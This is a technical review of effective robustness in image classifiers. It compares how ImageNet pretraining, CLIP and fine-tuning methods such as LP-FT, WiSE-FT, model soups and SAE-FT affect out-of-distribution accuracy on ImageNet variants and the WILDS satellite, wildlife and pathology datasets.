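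Ramanujan and colleagues also tested pretraining on DomainNet, which contains images of the same kinds of objects in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They trained models on each style and tested them on the others. A change of style nearly always requires extrapolation, yet for most pairs of styles the ImageNet-pretrained models followed the same line as those trained from scratch. The clear exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. On Camelyon17-WILDS, the new hospital's colours are mostly outside the training range, but ImageNet pretraining didn't produce reliable OOD accuracy. Pretraining may help only when the test images are unfamiliar, but these results show that it doesn't always help even then.

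Not all of the findings on iWildCam-WILDS carry over to the infographics. Merging ImageNet's classes into 232 broader ones removed the whole lift on the infographics but reduced it only slightly on iWildCam's wildlife photographs.

### Other kinds of pretraining and newer models

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on the WILDS datasets. Some had learned from labels, either on ImageNet or on a version with 14 million images and about 22,000 classes. Others had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, through either MoCo, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, or MAE, which hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. The table gives OOD scores with ordinary data augmentation, measured as worst-region accuracy for FMoW-WILDS and macro F1 for iWildCam-WILDS.

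| Pretraining | Network | FMoW-WILDS | iWildCam-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | ResNet-50 | 34.9 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet labels | Vision transformer | 34.5 | 38.9 |
| Larger ImageNet, labels | ResNet-50 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Larger ImageNet, labels | Vision transformer | 37.9 | 39.0 |
| MoCo | ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 34.5 |
| MoCo | Vision transformer | 36.2 | 34.0 |
| MAE | Vision transformer | 39.1 | 28.4 |

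MAE did best on the satellite images and worst on the wildlife photographs. Liu and colleagues suggest that labels teach a network to recognise a main object, which a wildlife photograph usually has and a satellite image doesn't. The three vision transformers pretrained on the standard ImageNet pictures were exposed to the same range of viewpoints, but their wildlife scores differ by more than 10 points, so what a network learns from its pretraining pictures evidently matters as well as what they show.

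Without the matching ID scores, these results can't show which networks are above the line. For example, pretraining on the larger ImageNet raised the ResNet-50's wildlife score by almost 9 points, but the whole gain could be movement along the line, as it was with CLIP.

The from-scratch baseline is harder to use with newer models. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3, a vision transformer with about 300 million weights that learned from images without labels. They found that training such a network from scratch was generally not viable on their four scientific datasets, which include FMoW and iWildCam. A from-scratch trend line would therefore have to come from other, probably smaller networks, and might have to be extrapolated far beyond their scores.

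Fine-tuning was not clearly the best way to use DINOv3 either. Compared with training a small classifier on the frozen network, it gave inconsistent gains across the four datasets and lowered performance on iWildCam.

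## Does CLIP's advantage on ImageNet variants carry over to WILDS?

Most of CLIP's advantage does not carry over to WILDS. Zero-shot CLIP, which has no training on the task, is far more accurate on ImageNet variants than the line for ImageNet-trained models predicts. On the WILDS image datasets, its accuracy is too low to be useful, and linear probes on CLIP's features fall close to the line that other models follow. The advantage on ImageNet also depends partly on how researchers measure it, because most of it disappears when they predict OOD accuracy from two ID test sets instead of one.

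### CLIP on the ImageNet variants

When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021, its zero-shot results showed greater effective robustness on ImageNet variants than any earlier model's. Miller and colleagues also tested two CLIP models, each with about 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Both were above the trend line on all seven shifted test sets, which included sketches, video frames and the ImageNet remake.

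*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) gives a more precise figure for one mid-sized CLIP model, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. Its zero-shot accuracy was 67.9% on ImageNet and averaged 57.4% across five variants. The paper's trend line for models pretrained on ImageNet alone predicts 27.1% on the variants, so CLIP's effective robustness was 30.3 points.

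That average covers very different tests. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists zero-shot accuracies for the same model of 61.9% on the ImageNet remake, 77.7% on paintings, sculptures and other renditions, 48.3% on sketches, and 50.0% on a set of especially hard photographs. The hard set contains only photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got wrong, which favours any model that makes different mistakes.

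CLIP's advantage is much smaller on ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set. The trend that Recht and colleagues found, extended down to CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 68.3%, predicts about 56% accuracy on ImageNetV2, and CLIP scores roughly 6 points higher than that.

### Why the training data seem to matter most

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in the pictures it was trained on, its use of captions, and its loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. CLIP's contrastive loss rewards the network for matching each picture to its own caption and penalises it for matching the picture to other captions in the same batch. Any of these differences could have made CLIP more robust.

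Fang and colleagues concluded in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022) that the pretraining data determined CLIP's robustness. In one test, they turned web captions into class labels and trained ordinary classifiers on the labeled images. This kept the web images but removed the free-form captions and the contrastive loss.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, made the opposite change by training CLIP models on ImageNet pictures, with captions that inserted the class name into "A photo of a …". These models and ordinary ImageNet classifiers followed the same clear line, so the contrastive loss doesn't seem to produce the advantage by itself. The experiment is weak evidence about richer captions, because these captions contained no more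 information than the labels.

Nguyen and colleagues (2022) then compared more sources of pretraining data and found that effective robustness varied with the source. Results from Shi and colleagues show the same pattern. They trained CLIP models on 15 million captioned pictures from either YFCC, a collection of Flickr uploads, or LAION, collected from across the web. The table shows how far the average effective robustness of each group of models exceeded that of ImageNet models, with ImageNet as the ID test set.

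| OOD test set | YFCC models | LAION models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet remake | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Renditions | 6.2 points | 18.9 points |
| Sketches | 3.2 points | 16.3 points |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |

LAION and Flickr help about equally on the remake, but LAION helps far more on renditions and sketches, probably because the wider web contains many drawings and other artworks, while Flickr is mostly photographs. If so, CLIP should have a smaller advantage on satellite images, camera-trap pictures and tumour slides, which are rare on the web compared with ordinary photographs.

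### Linear probes on the full WILDS training sets

Miller and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP's features and tested them on FMoW-WILDS, a dataset of satellite images. The probes did not deviate significantly from the trend line, whether the team used average or worst-region accuracy on either axis. On CIFAR-10, however, CLIP probes were above the line, especially the one based on a vision transformer. The team suggests that CLIP's web images contain far more objects relevant to CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks, than objects relevant to the satellite task.

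*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for zero-shot CLIP and linear probes on ImageNet and two WILDS datasets, all with ViT-B/16. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is average accuracy across five ImageNet variants, macro F1 on iWildCam-WILDS and worst-region accuracy on FMoW-WILDS.

| Dataset | Zero-shot, ID | Zero-shot, OOD | Linear probe, ID | Linear probe, OOD |
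|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 58.7 | 79.9 | 57.2 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 8.7 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 31.1 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 20.4 | 18.7 | 48.2 | 30.5 |

Training a probe on more than a million ImageNet images slightly lowered CLIP's OOD accuracy on the ImageNet variants, so its pretraining was evidently enough for them. But on the WILDS datasets, training on the task's own data raised the OOD score by 20 points for the wildlife photographs and 12 for the satellite images.

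The wildlife probe scored about the same as Koh and colleagues' ImageNet-pretrained baseline (47.0 ID and 31.0 OOD). The probe's ID score was 2.5 points lower, which might hint at a small surplus, but macro F1 is too noisy on this dataset to tell. On the same dataset, fine-tuned CLIP models showed no surplus over Ramanujan and colleagues' line for ImageNet-pretrained models.

The satellite probe is harder to interpret. Its ID accuracy is 11.5 points below that of Koh and colleagues' baseline, but its worst-region accuracy is only 1.8 points lower. CLIP's features may therefore help somewhat in the worst region. But two models can't establish a trend, and Miller and colleagues compared their probes with a much larger collection of models.

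### CLIP with small training sets

Pretraining might matter more when labelled data are scarce. Singh and colleagues tested this with small subsets of the training data, ranging from 1,370 to 25,931 wildlife photographs and from 3,000 to 30,000 tumour patches. They froze several pretrained ViT-B/16 networks and trained a simple classifier on each.

These scores are not comparable with the usual WILDS results because they use accuracy averaged over classes instead of macro F1, and the OOD images come from the validation cameras and the validation hospital instead of the official OOD test sets. The ID scores come from the ID validation sets. The table gives averages over three subset sizes.

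| Pretraining | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | Camelyon17, ID | Camelyon17, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.8% | 19.1% | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| Larger ImageNet, labels | 16.8% | 16.9% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet, labels | 22.3% | 18.6% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet without labels (MSN) | 24.8% | 19.7% | 86.4% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet without labels (DINO) | 27.4% | 19.8% | 86.9% | 84.3% |

On iWildCam, CLIP scored slightly below MSN and DINO, which learn by matching altered views of the same picture, and slightly above the network trained on ImageNet labels. Singh and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP did worse than ImageNet-pretrained models on both datasets is therefore too broad for iWildCam. The four OOD scores there are within 1.3 points of each other, so CLIP's much larger pretraining set brought no clear benefit.

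On Camelyon17, CLIP had the lowest OOD accuracy of the five models, 7 points behind DINO. The validation hospital's data come from few patients, so some of that difference could be due to chance. Still, CLIP shows no sign of the large advantage it has on ImageNet variants.

The published trend lines allow a rough comparison of effective robustness. With small ImageNet training sets, a CLIP probe averaged 50.8% ID and 27.5% OOD. The line predicts 17.0% OOD at that ID accuracy, so CLIP's features were about 10 points above it even after training on ImageNet labels. On iWildCam, the line predicts 18.4% OOD, and CLIP was only 0.7 points above it, less than the line's average error of 1.5 points.

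In both cases the baseline models had ImageNet pretraining, so these figures show only what CLIP adds to it.

### Where zero-shot CLIP falls

Singh and colleagues also compared zero-shot CLIP with their trend lines. The last two columns of the table show the OOD accuracy of an MSN network after training on the smallest subset and on the full training set.

| OOD data | CLIP, ID | CLIP, OOD | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness | MSN, smallest subset | MSN, full set |
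|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ImageNet variants | 67.9% | 57.4% | 27.1% | 30.3 | 18.7% | 46.6% |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 9.7% | 16.8% | 8.4% | 8.5 | 14.2% | 40.0% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 50.5% | 51.6% | 66.2% | −14.6 | 79.1% | 80.1% |

On the ImageNet variants, CLIP beats a network trained on all of ImageNet, even though CLIP uses no ImageNet labels. On iWildCam, it beats a network trained on 1,370 photographs but is far behind one trained on the full set. On Camelyon17, it does little better than chance, and training on just 3,000 labelled patches gives much better results than CLIP's pretraining alone.

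The effective robustness of −14.6 on Camelyon17 shows only that zero-shot CLIP can't do the task, not that it is unusually fragile. The trend line fits poorly there (R² = 0.50) and predicts 66% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy. Random guessing would therefore have an effective robustness of −16 points, even though its accuracy doesn't drop from one hospital to another.

Other tests gave similar results. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports zero-shot accuracies of 50.1% for ViT-B/16 and 64.2% for another CLIP model on Camelyon17's OOD data. Goyal and colleagues report 56.5% on PatchCamelyon, a different set of tumour patches. These models may do better with other class descriptions. Singh and colleagues used "a photo of a normal patch" and "a photo of a tumor patch", which are unlikely to resemble the captions of many microscope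 images.

The iWildCam result looks more like effective robustness, since the trend line fits well (R² = 0.96). Random guessing can't explain the result, because mixing guesses into a better model's predictions would leave it slightly below this line. But CLIP is more accurate on the new cameras than on the training cameras, and Goyal and colleagues' macro F1 scores show the same pattern. CLIP did not train on either group, so the training cameras should not be easier for it. The new cameras probably have more species or scenes that CLIP recognises.

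That pattern doesn't hold for camera traps in general. *WildIng* (2026) tested zero-shot CLIP on Terra Incognita, another camera-trap dataset, and reported 39.1% accuracy at locations labeled familiar and 34.7% at those labeled new. Zero-shot CLIP wasn't fine-tuned on images from the familiar locations, so the gap shows only that the test set from the new locations was harder for it.

On FMoW-WILDS, the scores available for CLIP are its average ID accuracy, 20.4%, and its worst-region OOD accuracy, 18.7%. Average OOD accuracy can't be lower than worst-region accuracy, so CLIP's is at least 18.7%. Baek and colleagues' published line for average accuracy predicts 17.1% at CLIP's ID accuracy, so CLIP is at least 1.6 points above the line.

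This is weak evidence of robustness, because a typical model with 60% ID accuracy would be 1.1 points above the same line if we replaced enough of its predictions with random guesses to lower its ID accuracy to 20.4%.

In 2026, Morelli and colleagues still described zero-shot performance on the two datasets as consistently low. However, their figures match those of Goyal and colleagues and may not be a new measurement. They also used the same model, ViT-B/16, so their results provide little evidence about newer or larger models.

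### When neither test set is in-distribution

An ordinary model's ID score benefits from training on data from the same source. A wildlife classifier, for example, has seen the backgrounds at the training cameras and learned which species often appear there, while zero-shot CLIP has not been trained on those cameras. If the two models were equally accurate on new cameras, the trained classifier would still score higher on the old ones. On a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, CLIP would be at the same height but further left, and therefore above the trend line for ordinary models.

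Miller and colleagues observed this effect with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers formed a separate trend above the CIFAR-10 line and closer to the diagonal when used zero-shot on CIFAR-10 and one of its remakes. They had no special robustness training and were not trained on web captions, but they had never trained on CIFAR-10. Two zero-shot CLIP models were only slightly above the CIFAR-10 line and below the trend of the ImageNet classifiers.

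The ImageNet classifiers still did worse on the remake than on the original. The team takes this as a sign that accuracy usually drops both because training on CIFAR-10 biases models towards the original pictures and because the new pictures are harder for current methods. People do about equally well on both sets.

Shi and colleagues found that the choice of ID test set can change which models appear more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using the ImageNet remake as the OOD test. The YFCC models appeared more robust over most of the accuracy range when the ID test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ID test set was held-out YFCC pictures.

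### Predicting from two ID test sets

Their remedy is to include both ID accuracies in the prediction. Let *x* be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and *y* its accuracy on a test set drawn from the web data. The predicted OOD accuracy β satisfies

logit(β) = *w*₁ · logit(*x*) + *w*₂ · logit(*y*) + *b*,

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are numbers fitted to many models. This describes a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is now measured from the plane.

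An invented example shows how a plane can remove an apparent advantage. Suppose *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both 0.5 and *b* is −0.3. An ImageNet-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on the web test, while a web-trained model scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on the web test. The plane predicts 53.1% OOD accuracy for both. If both models achieve that, neither has effective robustness.

Suppose a researcher looks only at ImageNet accuracy, where the web-trained model scores 50%. If the gap between ImageNet-trained models' scores on the two tests is constant on the logit scale, one that scores 50% on ImageNet would score 30% on the web test and 32.7% OOD. The web-trained model would then seem to have 20.4 points of effective robustness. A researcher who used only the web test would see the same false advantage for the ImageNet-trained model.

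Shi and colleagues built the web test sets by matching captions to ImageNet class names and holding out a balanced sample. They fitted the planes to models trained on ImageNet, on web data and on mixtures of the two. They also downloaded CLIP models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, but left these out of the fit. The table shows effective robustness averaged over four ImageNet variants.

| CLIP models | One ID test set | Two ID test sets |
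|---|---|---|
| Trained by the team on YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| Trained by the team on LAION | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| Downloaded, trained on YFCC | 5.98 points | 1.26 points |
| Downloaded, trained on LAION | 22.59 points | 1.30 points |

The downloaded LAION models are the more convincing test because they had no influence on the plane. Their average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. The team's own models helped determine the plane, which tends to pull their average error towards zero. A higher R² alone would also be weak evidence, because adding a second predictor can't worsen a fit.

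Although their average advantage is small, the downloaded LAION models kept a larger one on one test, renditions, where their effective robustness fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. It fell from 38.9 points to −1.3 on sketches and from 4.7 to 0.4 on the remake.

The same method explains much of the effective robustness that Miller and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. ImageNet models had 3.9 points of effective robustness on one of the CIFAR-10 remakes when CIFAR-10 was the only in-distribution test set, but only 0.6 points when ImageNet accuracy was also included.

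Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. That follows from their definition, which predicts a model's accuracy partly from its accuracy on LAION pictures. LAION probably contains many drawings, so accuracy on it may partly measure how well a model recognises drawings. Including that accuracy in the prediction would then account for CLIP's advantage on sketches, but someone who needs to classify sketches would still be better off with CLIP than with an ImageNet model of equal ImageNet accuracy.

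This reading is compatible with Fang and colleagues' conclusion. Both teams attribute CLIP's results on ImageNet variants to its training data, but they disagree on whether to call the benefit robustness or a result of training on more relevant pictures. The distinction matters less for WILDS, because CLIP's web data seem to contain too few relevant pictures to produce a large benefit.

### Could the same measure work on WILDS?

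Shi and colleagues' main experiments cover only variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Extending their method to WILDS would be difficult because it requires a test set drawn from each model's training data, and OpenAI has not released the data behind the original CLIP models. Researchers could instead use models trained on LAION, which is public.

The method also assumes that the two ID test sets are fairly similar to each other compared with the OOD data. This is reasonable for ImageNet and LAION when the OOD images are sketches. It seems wrong for FMoW-WILDS, where satellite images from 2012 are much more like those from 2017 than like typical web pictures. Accuracy on web pictures might then be a poor predictor of accuracy on either set of satellite images.

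The web test set would also need labels for the same classes. That may be feasible for wildlife, because captions often name the animal. It would be much harder for tumour patches, because few web captions indicate whether the centre of a small piece of tissue contains cancer.

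## Can the method of fine-tuning raise effective robustness?

The fine-tuning method can raise effective robustness on WILDS, but the gains are small and the evidence is mixed. On ImageNet variants, ordinary fine-tuning removes much of a pretrained model's robustness advantage, and several other methods keep part of it. On FMoW-WILDS, averaging a fine-tuned CLIP model's weights with the original ones gave higher worst-region accuracy than expected from the model's ID accuracy. On iWildCam-WILDS, results for weight averaging conflict, and most newer methods gain no more on new cameras than expected from their ID scores.

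### Effective robustness fades during training

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after each pass through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, and networks pretrained on a much larger Google image collection on ImageNet. Effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, it had disappeared on recreated versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, but some remained on test sets of artistic renditions and of objects in unusual positions. Networks trained from scratch had little effective robustness throughout training. Ramanujan and colleagues saw no rise and fall on iWildCam-WILDS, so the pattern may not be universal.

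The decline doesn't mean that the networks got worse on OOD data. Their OOD accuracy kept rising, but more slowly than the trend line. For ImageNet and its remake, the team's line is

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ID accuracy) − 0.4896.

Suppose a hypothetical network has 75% ID and 66% OOD accuracy midway through fine-tuning, and 85% ID and 75.2% OOD accuracy at the end. The trend line predicts OOD accuracies of 62.8% and 75.2%, so effective robustness falls from 3.2 points to zero while OOD accuracy rises by 9.2 points. Stopping midway would preserve the effective robustness, but the model would be less accurate both ID and OOD.

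At its peak, the best network also correctly classified a tenth of the test images that every standard ImageNet model got wrong, which made up 4.8% of the test set. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of right and wrong answers resembled that of the standard models. This fits Mania and Sra's suggestion that models rise above the line by getting different images right.

Reducing forgetting during fine-tuning didn't preserve effective robustness, though forgetting seems an obvious explanation for its loss. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the training data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness. Fine-tuning on only the hardest CIFAR-10 images did raise effective robustness, but it lowered final accuracy, and none of the training schedules that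 varied the difficulty of the images avoided this tradeoff.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes another explanation. An image classifier's final linear layer, the head, turns the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. Developers usually attach a head with random weights to a pretrained model and train both together. According to the paper, this changes the features of images similar to the fine-tuning data more than those of unfamiliar images. The head adapts to the changed features and then works poorly on the unfamiliar images.

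Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The pretrained network computes one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, and the head multiplies it by *v*. In every training example, *x*₂ is 0.

A linear probe changes only *v* and learns *v* = 2, which gives the right answer for every input. Fine-tuning also changes *b*₁. If *v* starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, *v*² − *b*₁² stays at −1, and training ends when *v* · *b*₁ = 2, at about *v* = 1.25 and *b*₁ = 1.60. Fine-tuning leaves *b*₂ at 1 because no training example involves it.

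Both models fit the training data perfectly. But for a new input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, the linear probe gives the correct answer, 2, while the fine-tuned model gives 1.25. Fine-tuning spoiled the ideal pretrained feature by changing only one of its two weights.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts at random, then under mild conditions the fine-tuned network has some OOD error at every point in training, so early stopping can't remove it. Their lower bound on the error grows with the starting head's distance from the best one, which suggests a remedy known as LP-FT:

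1. Train a linear probe on the frozen features.
2. Use the probe as the starting head and fine-tune the whole network.

In the example, *v* would start at 2, the training error would already be zero, and fine-tuning would change nothing.

The team compared the methods on ten OOD test sets, mostly with ResNet-50s. One test set contained satellite images from Africa and Europe, while the training images came from North America. The team created this split itself instead of using the official FMoW-WILDS split.

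| Method | Average ID | Average OOD | Satellite ID | Satellite OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 36.6% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% | 51.8% | 36.8% |

On average, LP-FT beat fine-tuning by 9.6 points OOD and 0.6 points ID. On the satellite images, LP-FT had lower ID accuracy than fine-tuning but higher OOD accuracy, so it has more effective robustness relative to any upward-sloping trend line. However, the linear probe did equally well OOD on these images, so the benefit came from leaving the pretrained features unchanged. The 90% confidence interval for fine-tuning's OOD accuracy was also wide, at ±3.5 points.

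Direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001, so its advantage may come from changing the features less overall.

A larger pretraining set doesn't necessarily protect a model from this kind of damage. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang and Cheung (2024) fine-tuned models on small datasets. CLIP models pretrained on the largest collections lost the most OOD accuracy and ended up below models pretrained on less data. Methods designed to limit forgetting helped, but fine-tuning still reduced robustness. The models pretrained on labelled images did not collapse this way.

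### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced a method called WiSE-FT. It starts from zero-shot CLIP, whose head comes from the text descriptions of the classes, and fine-tunes it in the ordinary way. It then averages each weight before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones. Setting α to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The team recommends 0.5 when there is no reason to choose another value. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute.

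Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning seems to stay in a region of similar solutions, where the networks between the two endpoints are also accurate. Averaging two networks trained from different random starts usually produces a useless network. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models also make different mistakes. In the experiments that trained only the head, the zero-shot model was more confident on most of the shifted test sets and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average's predictions tended to match those of the better model.

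For a large CLIP model, ViT-L, fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered average accuracy on five variants from 73.4% to 68.6%. WiSE-FT raised it to 76.9%, with slightly better ImageNet accuracy than fine-tuning. The line of Andreassen and colleagues gives the effective robustness on one of the five, the ImageNet remake:

| Model | ImageNet | Remake | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
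| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 64.7% | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 76.9% | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 77.7% | 1.8 |

Fine-tuning removed all of CLIP's effective robustness on the remake, and WiSE-FT restored about a third of it. On a remake of CIFAR-10, WiSE-FT raised a fine-tuned model's OOD accuracy by 1.7 points. The trend line predicts a gain of 1.9 points from the better ID accuracy, so WiSE-FT added no effective robustness there.

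The same team also tested ViT-L on two WILDS datasets. The OOD scores are worst-region accuracy for FMoW and macro F1 for iWildCam.

| Model | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28.0 | 23.8 | 15.1 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 73.3 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 39.9 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 73.0 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 46.1 |

On FMoW, WiSE-FT scored 3.5 points higher OOD than ordinary fine-tuning and slightly lower ID. On an upward-sloping trend line, a lower ID score corresponds to a lower OOD score, so WiSE-FT produced more effective robustness.

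On iWildCam both scores rose, so the answer depends on the slope of the line. A rough estimate starts from the fine-tuned model and assumes a slope of 1 on probit axes:

expected OOD = Φ( Φ⁻¹(OOD of fine-tuned) + Φ⁻¹(new ID) − Φ⁻¹(ID of fine-tuned) ).

The slope between ordinary fine-tuned CLIP models of two sizes is 1.08 on FMoW and 0.92 on iWildCam, so 1 is a reasonable guess for the slope of the trend line. With that slope, the expected score on the new cameras is 43.5, and WiSE-FT scored 2.6 points more. The slope would have to be about 1.7 to explain WiSE-FT's whole gain there. Macro F1 is noisy on iWildCam, so the extra 2.6 points could be partly due to chance.

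Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot model's weights helps even though the zero-shot model is so weak. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would give a worst-region accuracy of only about 35% on FMoW. The original weights may help by restoring some of the general features that fine-tuning distorted, which doesn't require CLIP to recognise the classes.

### Averaging several fine-tuned models

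*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averages the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different settings, such as learning rate and data augmentation. A uniform soup includes every model. A greedy soup tries models in order of validation accuracy and keeps each one only if it doesn't lower the soup's validation accuracy.

The team fine-tuned 72 copies of a small CLIP model on ImageNet, and the greedy soup includes five of them. The OOD column gives average accuracy on five ImageNet variants.

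| Model | ImageNet | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second best | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |

The uniform soup was 3.6 points more accurate OOD than the best single model despite slightly lower ImageNet accuracy, so it had more effective robustness. The greedy soup gained 2.9 points OOD and 0.7 on ImageNet, which also looks like a larger OOD gain than the trend line would predict.

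The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points OOD. In the WiSE-FT study, changing the learning rate shifted OOD accuracy by as much as 8 points but ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3. Fine-tuned CLIP models therefore don't all follow one tight line, and a new method may look robust because it was compared with a model whose fine-tuning settings happened to give low OOD accuracy.

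"Model soups" repeats the experiment with ViT-L on FMoW-WILDS and iWildCam-WILDS and describes the results as similar. It shows them in a graph without exact scores, so readers cannot calculate how much of the OOD gain exceeds what the trend line predicts.

### Changing the training objective

Other methods change the fine-tuning objective. FLYP keeps CLIP's original contrastive loss. It turns each label into a caption and trains both the image and text networks on the resulting image-caption pairs. Goyal and colleagues, who introduced FLYP, found that it outperformed more complicated methods, but they could not explain why.

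Several later methods try to preserve what CLIP already knows:

- **CAR-FT** encourages the image network to keep recognising the context of a picture.
- **CaRot** adds to the contrastive loss a penalty for departing from the predictions of a running average of the model's own weights.
- **StarFT** (2025) also uses the contrastive loss, and keeps the model's responses to descriptions of spurious cues close to those of the original CLIP.
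- **L2 regularisation** penalises the squared change in each image's features.

Morelli and colleagues introduced a more selective penalty, SAE-FT, in May 2026. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's features as a combination of a few active concepts from a large dictionary, such as "ladder" or "red paint". They train the autoencoder on the original CLIP and then freeze it. During fine-tuning, the model pays a penalty of

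λ₁ ‖Δ*r* − *W*Δ*s*‖² + (λ₂/*p*) · Σ |*s*ₖ|, summed over concepts *k* that were inactive in the original CLIP.

Δ*r* is the change in an image's features, Δ*s* is the change in its concept activations, and *W* maps concepts back to features. The first term discourages changes that the dictionary's *p* concepts can't express. The second discourages the model from using concepts that weren't active in the original CLIP for that image, but still lets it strengthen or weaken those that were.

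On ImageNet pictures, ordinary fine-tuning kept 19% of the original active concepts, WiSE-FT kept 43%, L2 regularisation 67% and SAE-FT 78%. This supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning replaces many pretrained features, although preserving them doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Results with a smaller CLIP model

Morelli and colleagues compared these methods on WILDS using CLIP's ViT-B/16. In the table, the surplus is a method's OOD score minus the OOD score expected from its ID score under the same rough formula as before.

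| Method | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | Surplus | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 0 | 68.6 | 40.2 | 0 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 3.0 | 61.5 | 40.3 | 7.3 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | −0.3 | 69.2 | 42.1 | 1.2 |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | −0.2 | 68.6 | 40.1 | −0.1 |
| CAR-FT | 45.8 | 37.0 | 2.7 | 68.4 | 40.7 | 0.7 |
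| CaRot | 40.6 | 29.2 | −0.4 | 51.9 | 26.8 | 2.1 |
| StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 | −1.2 | 68.4 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| L2 regularisation | 48.1 | 34.7 | −1.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 | 1.9 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 0.2 | 69.2 | 42.8 | 1.9 |

SAE-FT has the best OOD score on iWildCam, but its higher ID score predicts nearly all of its 2.5-point gain. The same is true of FLYP's gain. CAR-FT is the only method that beat ordinary fine-tuning on new cameras despite a lower ID score. Its OOD score is 2.7 points higher than its ID score predicts, but this difference is hard to trust because SAE-FT's OOD score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs.

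On FMoW, SAE-FT and L2 regularisation each gained 2.6 points in the worst region but only 0.6 points in-distribution (ID). SAE-FT's standard deviation there was 0.5 points, so the worst-region gain is better evidence of a small increase in effective robustness. The two methods tied, which suggests that, on FMoW, limiting how much the features change matters more than choosing which concepts to preserve.

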